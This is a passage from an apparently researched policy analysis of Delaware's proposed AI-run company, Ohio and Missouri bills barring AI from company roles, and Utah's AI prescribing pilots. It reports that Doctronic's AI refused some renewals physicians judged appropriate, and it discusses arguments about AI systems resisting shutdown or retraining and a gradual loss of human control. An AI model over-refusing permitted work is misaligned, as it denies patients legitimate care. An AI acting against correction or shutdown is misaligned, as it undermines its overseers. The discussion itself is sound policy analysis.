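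If the AI agent forges fire-safety certificates for its parasols, the AIC is liable, and a court will presume that the agent intended the forgery. Helen LLC's position is less clear. If Helen knew nothing, her LLC did not use the AIC to commit fraud. If she ignored two letters from worried hotels, the hotels could argue that she should have known, but they would still have to show that ignoring a fraud amounts to using the company to commit it. The words "caused or allowed" appear only in the exception about the company's purpose. So Helen LLC might be liable if it failed to notice that the agent had started lending money to hotels, but not if it failed to notice the forgery. The draft leaves the member liable under other laws for its own conduct, so the hotels could also try to prove that Helen LLC was negligent.

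The capital rules might undo much of this protection. Suppose a parasol catches fire and a hotel wins $5 million in damages, far more than the AIC owns. Section 81-402 requires the member to contribute whatever is needed to keep the company adequately capitalised, and section 81-403 lets a creditor enforce that duty. On a literal reading, the hotel could make Helen LLC pay the entire $5 million. The drafters probably did not intend this, since under the same bill the company's debts are the company's alone, and Zeberkiewicz has described protection from those debts as the incentive for joining. A judge would have to reconcile the provisions.

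Even if the hotel won that argument, it could collect only what Helen LLC owned, because the LLC's limited liability protects Helen's own savings. Applicants must prove they are adequately capitalised when they apply, but the draft doesn't clearly require them to stay that way. The AIC could buy insurance but would not have to.

Section 81-405 makes the member owe the AIC fiduciary duties of loyalty and care, but under section 81-702 only the member can sue in the AIC's name, so Helen LLC would have to sue itself. The duty of care therefore seems a weaker reason to supervise the agent than section 174 is for British directors, because in Britain a liquidator could bring the claim once the company had failed. The Delaware administrator could still expel Helen LLC for breaking the rules, and that threat might well influence a member more than the fiduciary duty does.

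### The argument over the liability shield

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) make the main public case for the bill in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, a firm that encodes laws and regulations into AI systems. They argue that AI agents can already run companies and that a ban would probably fail. They would rather give such agents a legal identity, so that their conduct is visible and an injured party has a definite target for a claim. They point out that the modern corporation and the public benefit corporation were also contested at first. They warn that without an accountable home in the United States, the business will move offshore and onto anonymous systems beyond the reach of any court.

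*Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) notes that the official who would run the programme and the founder of the firm leading its development wrote the article, so both have an interest in the result. Delaware's Department of State declined to tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm Ai or what agreements they had (*Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*). The article's argument may still be right, but this is a reason to publish the terms of any agreements before anyone votes.

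An AIC would give claimants a definite party to claim against, but they usually have one already. If Luna orders too many candles, the supplier can claim against Andon Labs, which is liable with all its assets. An AIC would be clearly labelled, but it might have far fewer assets. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that proposed the bill, said that AI agents are already making transactions and that no clear party is accountable when things go wrong. That is a serious problem when claimants can't trace an agent to any owner, but people who hide their agents won't apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General.

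Critics have focused on this point. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the idea "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia told WHYY that the proposal has no overall plan for dealing with the harm AI-run companies might cause. Andrew Baker of UC Berkeley thought the liability shield was too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*.

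Patibanda-Sanchez has replied, "We're not trying to shield liability," and says the aim is to define where liability falls. But Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that companies would join to test an autonomous business behind a liability shield, which he compared to the protection any LLC gives its owners.

An LLC is the right comparison, and it partly answers the critics. A firm can already form an ordinary Delaware LLC, have an AI system run it and keep limited liability, with no minimum capital, no log of the agent's actions, no warning to trading partners and no off switch. In most respects an AIC would be safer for outsiders. The exception is that courts sometimes make an LLC's owner pay when the company was merely the owner's instrument, and the draft would remove that argument against the member of an adequately capitalised AIC. That protection probably has some value for a firm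 that plans to give its agent detailed instructions.

A firm might choose an AIC over an LLC for its exemptions from regulation or for legal certainty. Patibanda-Sanchez herself once thought that an AI system probably couldn't start an LLC, because of the "human touches" in state rules, according to Government Technology. If a firm expects awkward questions from regulators or investors, it might accept the AIC's capital rules in return for a statute that plainly permits an AI manager. Otherwise, it can stay with the LLC.

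The best argument for the sandbox may be that it would produce evidence. Very little is known about how companies behave after months under AI management, and logs from even twenty AICs would help. But the firms that volunteered would be unusually careful, closely supervised and hoping for a permanent law, so two years of good behaviour from them would be weak evidence about the companies that would register once the committee was gone.

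### Comer's letter and the state of the bill

Opposition has also come from Congress. On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, demanding documents about the AIC. TechSpot reports that Comer asked about safety assessments and the industry's role in the project, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation limiting what states can do about AI. According to Le Fil IA's *Pas d'humain aux commandes* (2026), a French summary of an Ars Technica report, Comer thinks the AIC would help human owners avoid responsibility for an AI system's reckless acts, and suspects that opaque interests may be using state AI projects to shape regulation against their competitors.

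The draft only partly addresses Comer's first charge. An owner who used an AIC for fraud would be liable, but one who merely failed to supervise it might not be. The second charge is harder to assess because the terms between Delaware and Norm Ai remain private. Spotlight Delaware found no clear sign that a large company or lobbying group had asked for the bill. But in April, the billionaire Mark Cuban posted that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin (a digital currency pegged to an ordinary one). Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox project.

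Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. Comer may not have long to pursue the matter. CBS News' *Top Oversight Democrat sends letters to 12 people close to Trump* reports that the Democrat Robert Garcia is expected to chair the committee in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Delaware's legislators also return in January and may take up the bill then. Quinn reported that nobody had introduced the bill as of 19 November. It would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each chamber because it imposes a tax.

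### Competing for registrations

The tax is $1,000 a year for each AIC. More than two million companies have their legal home in Delaware, and their taxes and fees bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission in June that a new type of company would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues". The sandbox itself would raise very little. Even 20,000 AICs would produce only $20 million, or 1% of what Delaware already collects from companies. The state would gain more if the AIC became permanent and popular, and Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to move it into ordinary law if the tests go well.

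Delaware also has a position to defend as the legal home of more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies, and Elon Musk and others have attacked its reputation. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, told WHYY that the state would be "irresponsible to ignore" AI-run companies, given how many businesses register there.

LoPucki predicted in 2018 that states which sell registrations would not stop software from controlling companies. Patibanda-Sanchez's remarks fit that prediction closely. The draft fits it less well, because a state interested only in fees would not exclude banks, demand capital or close the programme after 30 months. But competition could later lead Delaware to drop those conditions. If another state or country offered an AI-managed company with no minimum capital, Delaware's legislators would come under pressure to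 relax the state's requirement. The official who sets that minimum is also responsible for registrations.

### Argentina and the company nobody owns

In a *Financial Times* article summarised in Mentat's *The human-optional corporation*, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, called for a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots would run entirely. It would need no human shareholder, owner or director. Mentat contrasts this with the companies that Wyoming and the Marshall Islands already allow software to run, all of which still assume that a human is involved somewhere. Bayern's memberless LLC does not make that assumption, but a court might not accept it, whereas Milei's version would have a government's approval from the start.

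Argentina's 2026 company-law bill also deals with a *sociedad automatizada*, or automated company. Milei's newspaper article is better evidence of what he wants than of what Argentine law would require, because an article can skip matters that legislation has to settle, such as who signs for the company and who is liable for its debts.

The difference from Delaware is clearest when one asks the four questions of each proposal.

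| | Delaware's draft | Milei's non-human corporation |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the human? | A member representative, and usually whoever owns the member | Nobody is required |
| What can they know? | The member can see every record | No owner or director need exist to look |
| Can they stop the system? | The member must swear that it can, and may dissolve the company | Only outsiders could, such as a court or a supplier of computing power |
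| What do they lose if they fail? | The member's capital, and possibly more, but nothing specified for the representative | Nobody need have anything at stake |

Delaware's draft is strong on knowledge and on stopping the system, but weak on who the human is. The member has the rights that matter, but it is a company, and the one human the draft requires it to appoint has no duty to use those rights. In many AICs this would do no harm, because an owner with money at risk would be watching. It would matter if the member were a shell company with a hired representative, which is how the trade in nominee directors already works.

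Under Milei's proposal, as with a memberless LLC, prosecutors might have nobody to charge. Courts and officials could still freeze the company's accounts, seize its property or strike it off the register. Banking rules would give other countries some protection. Banks in most places must identify the people who own or control a corporate customer, and when they can't find an owner they normally record a senior manager. A company with neither would struggle to open an account, though it could try to use digital currency instead.

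Companies with no owner might stay rare, for the same reason that Bayern's method has little appeal to most founders. But they would matter more to the argument about gradual loss of control than their number suggests. Kulveit and colleagues grant that humans might go on owning AI-run companies and profiting from them. An AIC would be such a company, because its profits belong to its member and normally reach a human in the end. A company with no owner would keep its profits, and its AI system would decide how to spend them.

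## Ohio, Missouri and other states: bills to bar AI from company roles

Legislators in Ohio and Missouri were proposing to ban AI managers while Delaware's officials were drafting a type of company whose manager must be an AI agent. The Ohio and Missouri bills are proposed exclusion laws, which declare that AI systems are not legal persons. AI Frontiers counts twelve states where legislators have introduced such bills since 2022. Four states have enacted one, but none of these laws has a rule on whether an AI system may run a company.

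### Ohio House Bill 469

Representative Thad Claggett, a Republican who chairs the Ohio House's technology committee, introduced *H. B. No. 469* in September 2025. Under section 1357.04, no AI system could "be designated, appointed, or serve as any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in a corporation, partnership or other legal entity. Any purported appointment would be void. The bill sets no fine for making such appointments and does not assign any official to look for them.

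The ban covers officers and managers as well as directors, so it reaches more posts than the director rules in Britain and Delaware. But it only excludes AI systems and does not require a natural person. The bill counts companies as persons, so one company could still manage another wherever Ohio law already allows it, and the managing company could follow software's instructions.

Under section 1357.05, the law would not recognise an AI system as able to own or control property, and whatever the system generates or manages would belong to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". A different party may be responsible for each of these. If an agent like Luna designed a valuable brand for an Ohio shop, both the laboratory that built the model and the firm that used it could claim the brand. The section would not stop an agent from moving money in a company's bank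 account, since the account belongs to the company.

The rules on liability are broader. The owner or user who "directed or employed the AI" is responsible for any harm it causes, directly or indirectly, even through misuse. Developers and manufacturers are liable for defects, but not for someone else's misuse unless they were negligent or the design was faulty. The AI system itself cannot be liable. The bill defines an owner as anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates the system, or otherwise has authority over it. That definition includes developers, so the rule for owners seems to make them responsible for misuse that the rule for developers excuses.

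Owners must also maintain "proper oversight and control measures" over any AI system that could affect people's welfare, property or safety, and failing to do so may be negligence. They can't reduce their liability by labelling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained".

Claggett's main aim is to stop people from blaming their software. He told the Ohio Capital Journal, in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, that courts should find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". He also has a religious reason for the bill, because he believes that God made only humans in his image and that a machine can therefore never be sentient, however well it imitates a person. According to Fox News, he wants the bill to keep humans firmly in control of machines, which makes it one of the few bills on company roles with that stated purpose.

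The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists the witnesses at the committee's three hearings in October and November 2025. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported the bill, arguing that it would close a loophole through which a corporation could deploy an AI system, let it cause harm, and then deny responsibility for what its "AI agent" had done. TechNet, a trade group whose members include several leading AI firms, opposed the bill. It called the liability rules "an existential risk" for developers and said they were unnecessary because product liability law already covers negligent design.

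Cory Scott, who runs a cybersecurity and privacy centre at Cleveland State University, approved of the bill's aim but disagreed with TechNet about existing law. Scott said product liability generally doesn't apply to software because software isn't tangible property. Extending it would be a significant burden for any software company and could be prohibitive for open-source developers, so Scott asked for an exemption for them. Scott and TechNet agreed that the bill defines AI too broadly, and Scott thought it would cover spellcheck and satellite navigation. Claggett promised to tighten the definition.

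He has very little time left to do so. The bill was still in committee in August 2026 with no fourth hearing, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation* page. In November, Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* that the state was unlikely to pass any AI rules before its December deadline. Ohio's legislature works in two-year terms, and bills that haven't passed by the end of a term die, as the law firm Benesch explains in *Ohio's 2024 Lame Duck Session* (2025). If this bill dies, Claggett or someone else would have to reintroduce it in 2027.

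### A manager who approves everything

Suppose Helen now runs her garden furniture business through an Ohio LLC and is its only manager. An AI system prepares every contract, price and hiring decision, and Helen approves them all without reading them. Section 1357.04 would probably not affect her. Nobody has appointed the AI to any position, so a court would have no appointment to treat as void.

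A lawyer suing the company could argue that the ban covers any AI system that "serves" as a manager, and a court might agree that Helen's system does so in all but name. But the section's only remedy is to void the appointment. It sets no penalty for letting an AI system do a manager's work without being appointed, and it doesn't cancel the contracts the system arranged. A broad reading would also outlaw Luna's job as store manager, and perhaps software that assigns warehouse shifts. A judge would therefore have good reason to read the section as a rule about legal offices.

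The liability rules could affect Helen much more. She operates the system and has authority over it, so she may be its "owner" under the bill, alongside her company. She would then have a personal duty to oversee it, and approving everything unread would be strong evidence that she had broken that duty. If the system rejected every applicant over forty, those applicants could argue that Helen herself owed them damages. In Britain, they could usually claim only against the company. A court might reject that argument because managers normally act on the company's behalf. Even so, the duty of oversight gives Helen a stronger reason to check the system than the ban on AI managers does.

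The bill doesn't define proper oversight. "Control measures" would presumably include some way of stopping the system, but Helen might not learn what a court expected of her until something had gone wrong.

Section 1357.11 protects parent companies and "key stakeholders" from paying for a company's violations unless the claimant can prove that somebody deliberately underfunded the company to escape paying damages, that the corporate structure hid or deflected liability, or that the parent or stakeholder directly controlled decisions about the AI while using layers of companies as a shield. Because the third ground requires direct control, an owner who sets up several companies and then never looks at the AI is less likely to be liable under it than one who supervises closely.

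The ban would have more effect on companies open about using AI. It would prohibit Li's plan for a minority of AI directors but not Helen's arrangement. A firm that wanted an official AI manager could also register in Delaware, if Delaware enacts its bill, and do business in Ohio. HB 469's wording isn't limited to companies formed in Ohio, but American courts usually let the state of registration decide who may manage a company.

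### Missouri's versions

Missouri legislators appear to have proposed the ban first. An official summary from the Missouri House of Representatives shows that a 2025 bill there already sought to bar AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers. Senator Mike Moon's bill for the 2026 session, the Missouri General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 859*, matches Ohio's almost word for word, and the two almost certainly share a source. Both define "emergent properties" but never use the term, an oddity that the Ohio legislature's lawyer, Strohacker (2025), points out in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*.

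Moon's bill and Ohio's differ most on when a company's owners can be held liable. Both list the same three situations. Ohio's bill requires a claimant to prove one of them, which limits what a court can do. Moon's bill lists them as grounds on which courts may hold owners liable, so its wording is tougher on owners.

A Missouri House committee combined two similar bills into *House Committee Substitute for House Bill Nos. 1746 & 1769*. The substitute kept the ban on company roles, dropped the rules on owners' liability, and narrowed the definition of a developer to exclude people who release open-source systems free of charge. A firm could show that it had overseen its AI system properly by following Missouri's standards for managing AI risk or, where the state had none, a framework from NIST, the federal standards agency. A firm that did so would not face punitive damages or criminal liability,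 even in cases of gross negligence.

Unlike Ohio's bill, this gives Helen something definite to do. The NIST framework sets out how organisations can identify, measure and manage risks, but much of the evidence that a firm follows it is paperwork. Helen's company could adopt the policies and commission the assessments while she went on approving every decision without reading it, and a court might have to accept that as proper oversight.

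None of the Missouri bills became law. Ungovr, which tracks AI legislation, records that the combined House bill died when the session ended in May 2026. Another Senate bill, SB 1012, got further. Its committee version also barred AI systems from holding company offices, according to LegiList's *SB 1012*. The Senate passed an amended version on 6 May, but a House committee heard the bill and voted against it on 12 May, as FastDemocracy's *SB 1012* shows.

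NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, had urged that committee to reject the bill. Its *Testimony in Opposition to Missouri SB 1012* (2026) mainly objects that the bill would apply product liability to AI and treat anyone who substantially modified a system as its developer. A company that fixed a security flaw could then become liable for whatever the system did afterwards. NetChoice did not object to a ban on AI officers and directors, and neither did TechNet in the Ohio Capital Journal's account of its testimony. The most likely reason is that such a ban would impose almost no burden on their members.

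### Laws that only deny personhood

The exclusion laws that have passed are much narrower. The table gives the four enacted laws and Oklahoma's bill, which came close.

| State | Enacted? | Main rule | Company roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, HB 720 | Yes, 2022 | No legal personhood for AI, animals, inanimate objects or environmental entities | No rule |
| North Dakota | Yes, 2023 | No legal personhood for AI | No rule |
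| Utah | Yes, 2024 | No government body may recognise AI as a legal person | No rule |
| Tennessee, SB 837 | Yes, April 2026 | "Person" in the state code excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines | No direct rule, but AI can't hold a post that another statute reserves for a "person" |
| Oklahoma, HB 3546 | No | No personhood for AI, animals, inanimate objects or parts of the environment | No rule; existing corporations and associations keep their status |

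Tennessee's law is the most surprising of these because it does not itself bar AI from company roles, although its sponsors were worried about them. The Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) lists the appointment of AI-powered robots as chief executives among the reasons for the bill. The original text also defined "life" and limited "natural person" to living members of the human species. LegiList's *SB 837* reports that the Senate replaced all of this in April with one sentence on the meaning of "person". A Tennessee company could still call a robot its chief executive unless another statute requires the holder of that post to be a person.

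Oklahoma's House passed HB 3546 by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but LegiList's *HB 3546* records no action on it after 21 April. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that its sponsor, Cody Maynard, said he might reintroduce some of his AI proposals in new versions, though he can run only eight bills a year. In Kentucky, Democratic Representative Adrielle Camuel is introducing a similar bill that would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

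None of these laws would stop an AI system from running a company, because the company is already a legal person. The company signs the lease, owns the inventory, employs the staff and gets sued, and the software only has to make the decisions. Andon Market could open in Idaho on the same terms, and the laws wouldn't affect Bayern's memberless LLC either.

AI Frontiers accepts that the laws have little immediate effect, since AI systems had no legal rights to lose. The laws mainly prevent judges from recognising AI personhood. The article also suggests that companies run by AI agents could provide evidence on whether legal incentives influence an AI system's behaviour.

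### Whether it is too early to rule out AI personhood

AI Frontiers nevertheless calls the laws premature. It doubts that today's language models should have legal personhood, but argues that some limited status might later help courts handle cases where an AI agent causes harm and no human is clearly at fault. It would prefer narrower bans on specific dangers, such as AI voting or AI access to bank accounts.

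*Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, published in The Regulatory Review in June 2026, objects that none of the laws and bills it examined would expire or require anyone to review the science. Several of them, including Ohio's, declare that AI systems are not conscious. The article cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. It suggests that such laws should lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a finding by a body such as the National Academies should trigger a review.

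Its claim that these laws close the question "permanently" is too strong, because a legislature can repeal an ordinary statute. But repeal needs a majority willing to act. If the laws expired after ten years, their supporters would instead need a majority to renew them.

The objection about consciousness is also weak against a ban on AI directors. Companies aren't conscious either, but Britain's unused ban on corporate directors rests on the need to hold somebody accountable. Ohio's legislators could delete all references to sentience from HB 469 and keep the ban in section 1357.04 unchanged.

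The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein go further and argue that giving AI systems some legal rights would make people safer. They mean future systems that pursue their own goals, some of which conflict with ours. If the law treats such a system as property, its owner can switch it off or retrain it at any time, and the system gains nothing by obeying the law. The two sides are then in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has a reason to disable the other first even though both would be better off if neither did.

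Salib and Goldstein would change the incentives by letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. A system that earns money from many small deals with people would lose all its future earnings if it attacked them. It would also have assets that a court could take. As AI Frontiers points out, this reasoning doesn't require the system to be conscious, any more than fining a corporation requires the corporation to be. The sections of HB 469 on property and liability would block the proposal, but the ban on company roles would not, because the proposed rights don't include a seat on a board.

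The argument works only if an AI system values what it owns and expects to be around to use it. A system that can copy itself may not care much about a judgment against one copy, and AI Frontiers concedes that nobody yet knows whether legal incentives would change how such systems behave. The same rights could let AI systems build up wealth and political influence. Trading with people might give an AI system a good reason not to attack them, but the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen without an attack, through lawful trade.

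Supporters of exclusion laws reply that AI personhood would give companies someone else to blame. In SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, Maynard says he wanted to act early so that companies "can't shift off any accidents onto the AI". The law professor Sital Kalantry says that if a self-driving car were legally a person, its victims might be unable to hold its manufacturer liable. Another law professor, Michael Froomkin, agrees that the people who build such systems might argue that they weren't responsible for them. But he thinks it would be more useful to settle whether a chatbot is a product or a service, because the two have very different liability rules.

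This is a good reason not to make AI systems legal persons carelessly, but no American state has done so, and a firm can already limit its liability by putting its AI agent in a thinly funded LLC. As the lawyer Katherine Forrest explains to SAN, whether the parent company is liable depends partly on whether the firm kept up the corporate formalities. Moon's bill in Missouri would weaken this protection, which the laws in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee do not change.

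Supporters could make a better case for acting early on company roles. Few businesses have AI directors or officers to defend today. If such appointments become common and profitable, the firms that benefit will have money to spend fighting a ban, the kind of political pressure Kulveit and colleagues expect. A bill containing only the ban might pass more easily now, since the trade groups' objections were to the liability rules. But it would leave out the duty of oversight, the part of HB 469 most likely to make Helen read what she approves.

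## Doctors, therapists and lawyers: licences only humans can hold

Professional licences are much stricter than the rules about company directors. Almost any adult can be a director, and a company may let software do all of the director's work. A doctor needs years of training and exams, and a licensing board can suspend or strike off one who practises badly. The law also bans anyone without a licence from practising, and the ban applies to each act, such as prescribing a drug, whatever the person's job title. Andon Labs didn't need permission to let its AI agent Luna run a shop, but a company that let an AI agent prescribe antibiotics would normally break the law with the first prescription.

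A licensed professional also has more to lose than a nominee director. Phil Crowshaw, the nominee director on Sark, earned as little as £50 from a directorship, whereas losing a licence ends a doctor's career. And if a doctor refuses to sign something, the owners of the business have to find another licensed doctor, not just any adult who needs the money.

A company that wants AI to do licensed work has two main options. It can ask the state not to enforce the ban, or find a licensed human to sign what the software produces. Utah's experiments with AI prescribing involve both.

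### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can relax a state rule for one company for a limited period if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. In October 2025 the office and the state's licensing division signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI health assistant answers patients' questions online. The agreement allowed Doctronic's AI to renew prescriptions, and the service was live by January 2026.

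In Utah, Doctronic's AI can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including psychiatric medication and birth control, for 30, 60 or 90 days. A licensed clinician must already have prescribed the drug, and the AI can't change the treatment or renew controlled substances. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the AI must ask about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and whether the drug still works. It must pass complicated cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for one.

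Doctors check less of the AI's work with each of three successive phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. This phase was originally due to end after 250 renewals in total. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that each group of drugs now needs 250 renewals of its own, and that the office must approve the move to the second phase.

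Accounts of the second phase differ. The Department of Commerce describes clinicians reviewing renewals soon after the AI issues them, and Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* puts the number of patients at 1,000. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample only 10% of cases for review. In the third phase, doctors would check a random sample.

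Fierce Healthcare also reports results from the first five months, when Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of them, and the physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians thought the renewal was appropriate. The AI declined to renew in the other 28%, and physicians thought it had been too cautious in 31% of those refusals. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more.

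The 97% figure is less informative than the 91%. A second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. The physicians also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed a question the AI should have asked. The experiments on automation bias suggest that some of them would have accepted a bad recommendation because the AI had made it. Utah has started an independent review, which should help with some of these problems.

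After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy recorded no serious safety incidents in its update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Where clinicians had disagreed with the AI, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found some weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have strong evidence of benefits. Two drugs have since come off the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

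Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, so the results come from a system in which the AI proposed and a doctor decided. They are weak evidence of how safe the AI would be deciding alone. The first term ran until October 2026, and the law allows up to two one-year extensions.

### The named prescriber

Every prescription in the Utah pilots carries the name of a licensed human doctor. In its FAQ, the office presents this as proof that somebody is always accountable, and describes the doctors' licensing standards as "untouched".

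The Doctronic agreement is hard to reconcile with that. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the version the parties signed, despite its title. In it, the licensing division promises not to take action over the AI's unlicensed practice. It makes a similar promise to any doctor whose only part in a renewal is "being the named prescriber", but the doctor loses this protection from discipline by dealing directly with the patient or another health care provider.

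So the agreement treats a figurehead more leniently than a doctor who gets involved. Suppose the AI renews a drug that a patient should have stopped taking. The division won't discipline the named prescriber if they left everything to the AI, but that promise would arguably not apply if they had phoned the patient first. The drafters probably wanted to keep ordinary standards for doctors who treat patients, which is sensible. But the agreement gives doctors who want to stay protected a reason not to look more closely.

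This matters less in the first phase, because a doctor who reviews and approves a renewal is arguably doing more than lending their name. From the second phase onwards, the named prescriber may know nothing about the patient, may hear of a mistake only after the pharmacist has dispensed the drug, and probably won't lose their licence over it.

Patients can still sue, and the office requires companies to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or set aside their own money for claims. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello said it was unclear whether the company behind the AI would bear the responsibility that normally falls on the doctor who signs. She said courts haven't decided this, mostly because nobody has asked them to. So the named doctor could still be sued, though an insurer might well pay.

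In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The board had learned of the pilot only after it went live. The members argued that every renewal needs a fresh clinical judgment, because the patient may have developed side effects or started taking another drug. They also argued that people who keep renewing without one can stay on a poor treatment for years. The state refused the next day, replying that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that the board's role was advisory.

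In its proposal to the state, Doctronic described ordinary practice differently. It said clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, or by working through a standard set of questions. It also said that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. Both the board and the company may be right. The board described what a careful doctor does, and an AI that asks every patient about side effects could be better than a busy doctor who asks none, even if it's worse than the careful one.

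The dispute also showed a weakness in licensing as a check on AI. Doctors usually have a large say in who may practise medicine, but here two state offices set the rule aside without consulting the board that represents that expertise. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, defended its competence to do so in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, saying that the Department of Commerce redraws the lines between professions all the time. Utah has let nurse practitioners, pharmacists and some psychologists prescribe, but these are all people who can lose their own licences. The board and the office have since set up a joint working group.

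### Nolla Health and first prescriptions

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also lists renewal pilots by two other companies, Legion Health and August AI. The office's pilot with Nolla Health, which began in autumn 2026, goes further because the AI diagnoses the patient and chooses the treatment. Nolla Health's app treats mild to moderate acne in adults. According to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026), the app photographs the patient's face, asks about their medical history and calculates a severity score. It refers severe cases to a human doctor. For the others, it can choose only from an approved list of treatments applied to the skin.

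*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes another pilot that reduces doctors' oversight in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day. After that, a physician checks a sample once a week. The pilot ends in October 2027 and has no results yet.

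Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases. If they disagree with 4% in the pilot, they will object to about four of the first 100 patients' prescriptions, and to about 16 of the next 400, when the patients already have them. This is usually tolerable for an acne cream, because the patient can stop using it. After the 500th patient, doctors will never see most of the prescriptions, and a weekly sample could easily miss a rare fault.

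The price makes doctors unlikely to keep checking everything. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, that pays for two minutes a month, even if the company spends nothing on anything else.

Nolla's AI makes a harder judgment than Doctronic's, but about much safer drugs. Nolla Health also worked with the medical board before the launch, which suggests that the board's complaint had some effect. In both pilots, the AI is allowed to act independently once it has agreed with doctors for long enough. This resembles the training of a junior doctor, but the AI's supervisors work for a company whose business depends on the AI passing, which isn't usually true of a junior doctor's supervisors.

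Eric Bressman, a University of Pennsylvania physician quoted by Sunil, said of the Doctronic pilot that Utah was in effect "giving something that is not human a medical license". Legally, the companies' agreements with the state give them less than a licence would. Each agreement covers one product, and the state can end it at any time for any reason, whereas a doctor who might lose a licence is normally entitled to a hearing. Utah could therefore stop Doctronic's AI more easily than it could stop a bad doctor. Bressman and other experts aren't necessarily against AI prescribing, but they want it held to standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

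### The bill to make AI a prescriber

Utah can relax only its own laws. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla Health's app is a medical device that needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and whether federal law allows an AI tool to prescribe at all. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer the drug. This is probably one reason the Utah pilots keep a human name on every prescription.

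The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill that Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced that January, would remove this obstacle. An AI system would count as a practitioner if a state statute authorised it to prescribe the drug in question and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the system. Utah's agreements probably wouldn't meet the first condition, because they are promises not to enforce the state's rules rather than statutes.

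The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Schweikert's similar 2023 bill expired. This one will also expire unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

State legislators who want to write their own statute could start from the *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts such bills for conservative state legislators. The bill would create an advisory board on autonomous clinical practice within the state's licensing division. It wouldn't cover software that only advises a clinician who keeps the authority to decide. Delaware took the opposite approach with its 2026 law against nonhuman doctors and nurses.

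If Schweikert's bill became law, an AI system could prescribe without any doctor's name attached. That would at least be more honest than naming a doctor who had no part in the decision. But a patient who took the wrong drug would lose the most obvious person to sue, and the bill doesn't make the company liable in the doctor's place. A state would have to do that in its own statute.

### Doctors who own practices on paper

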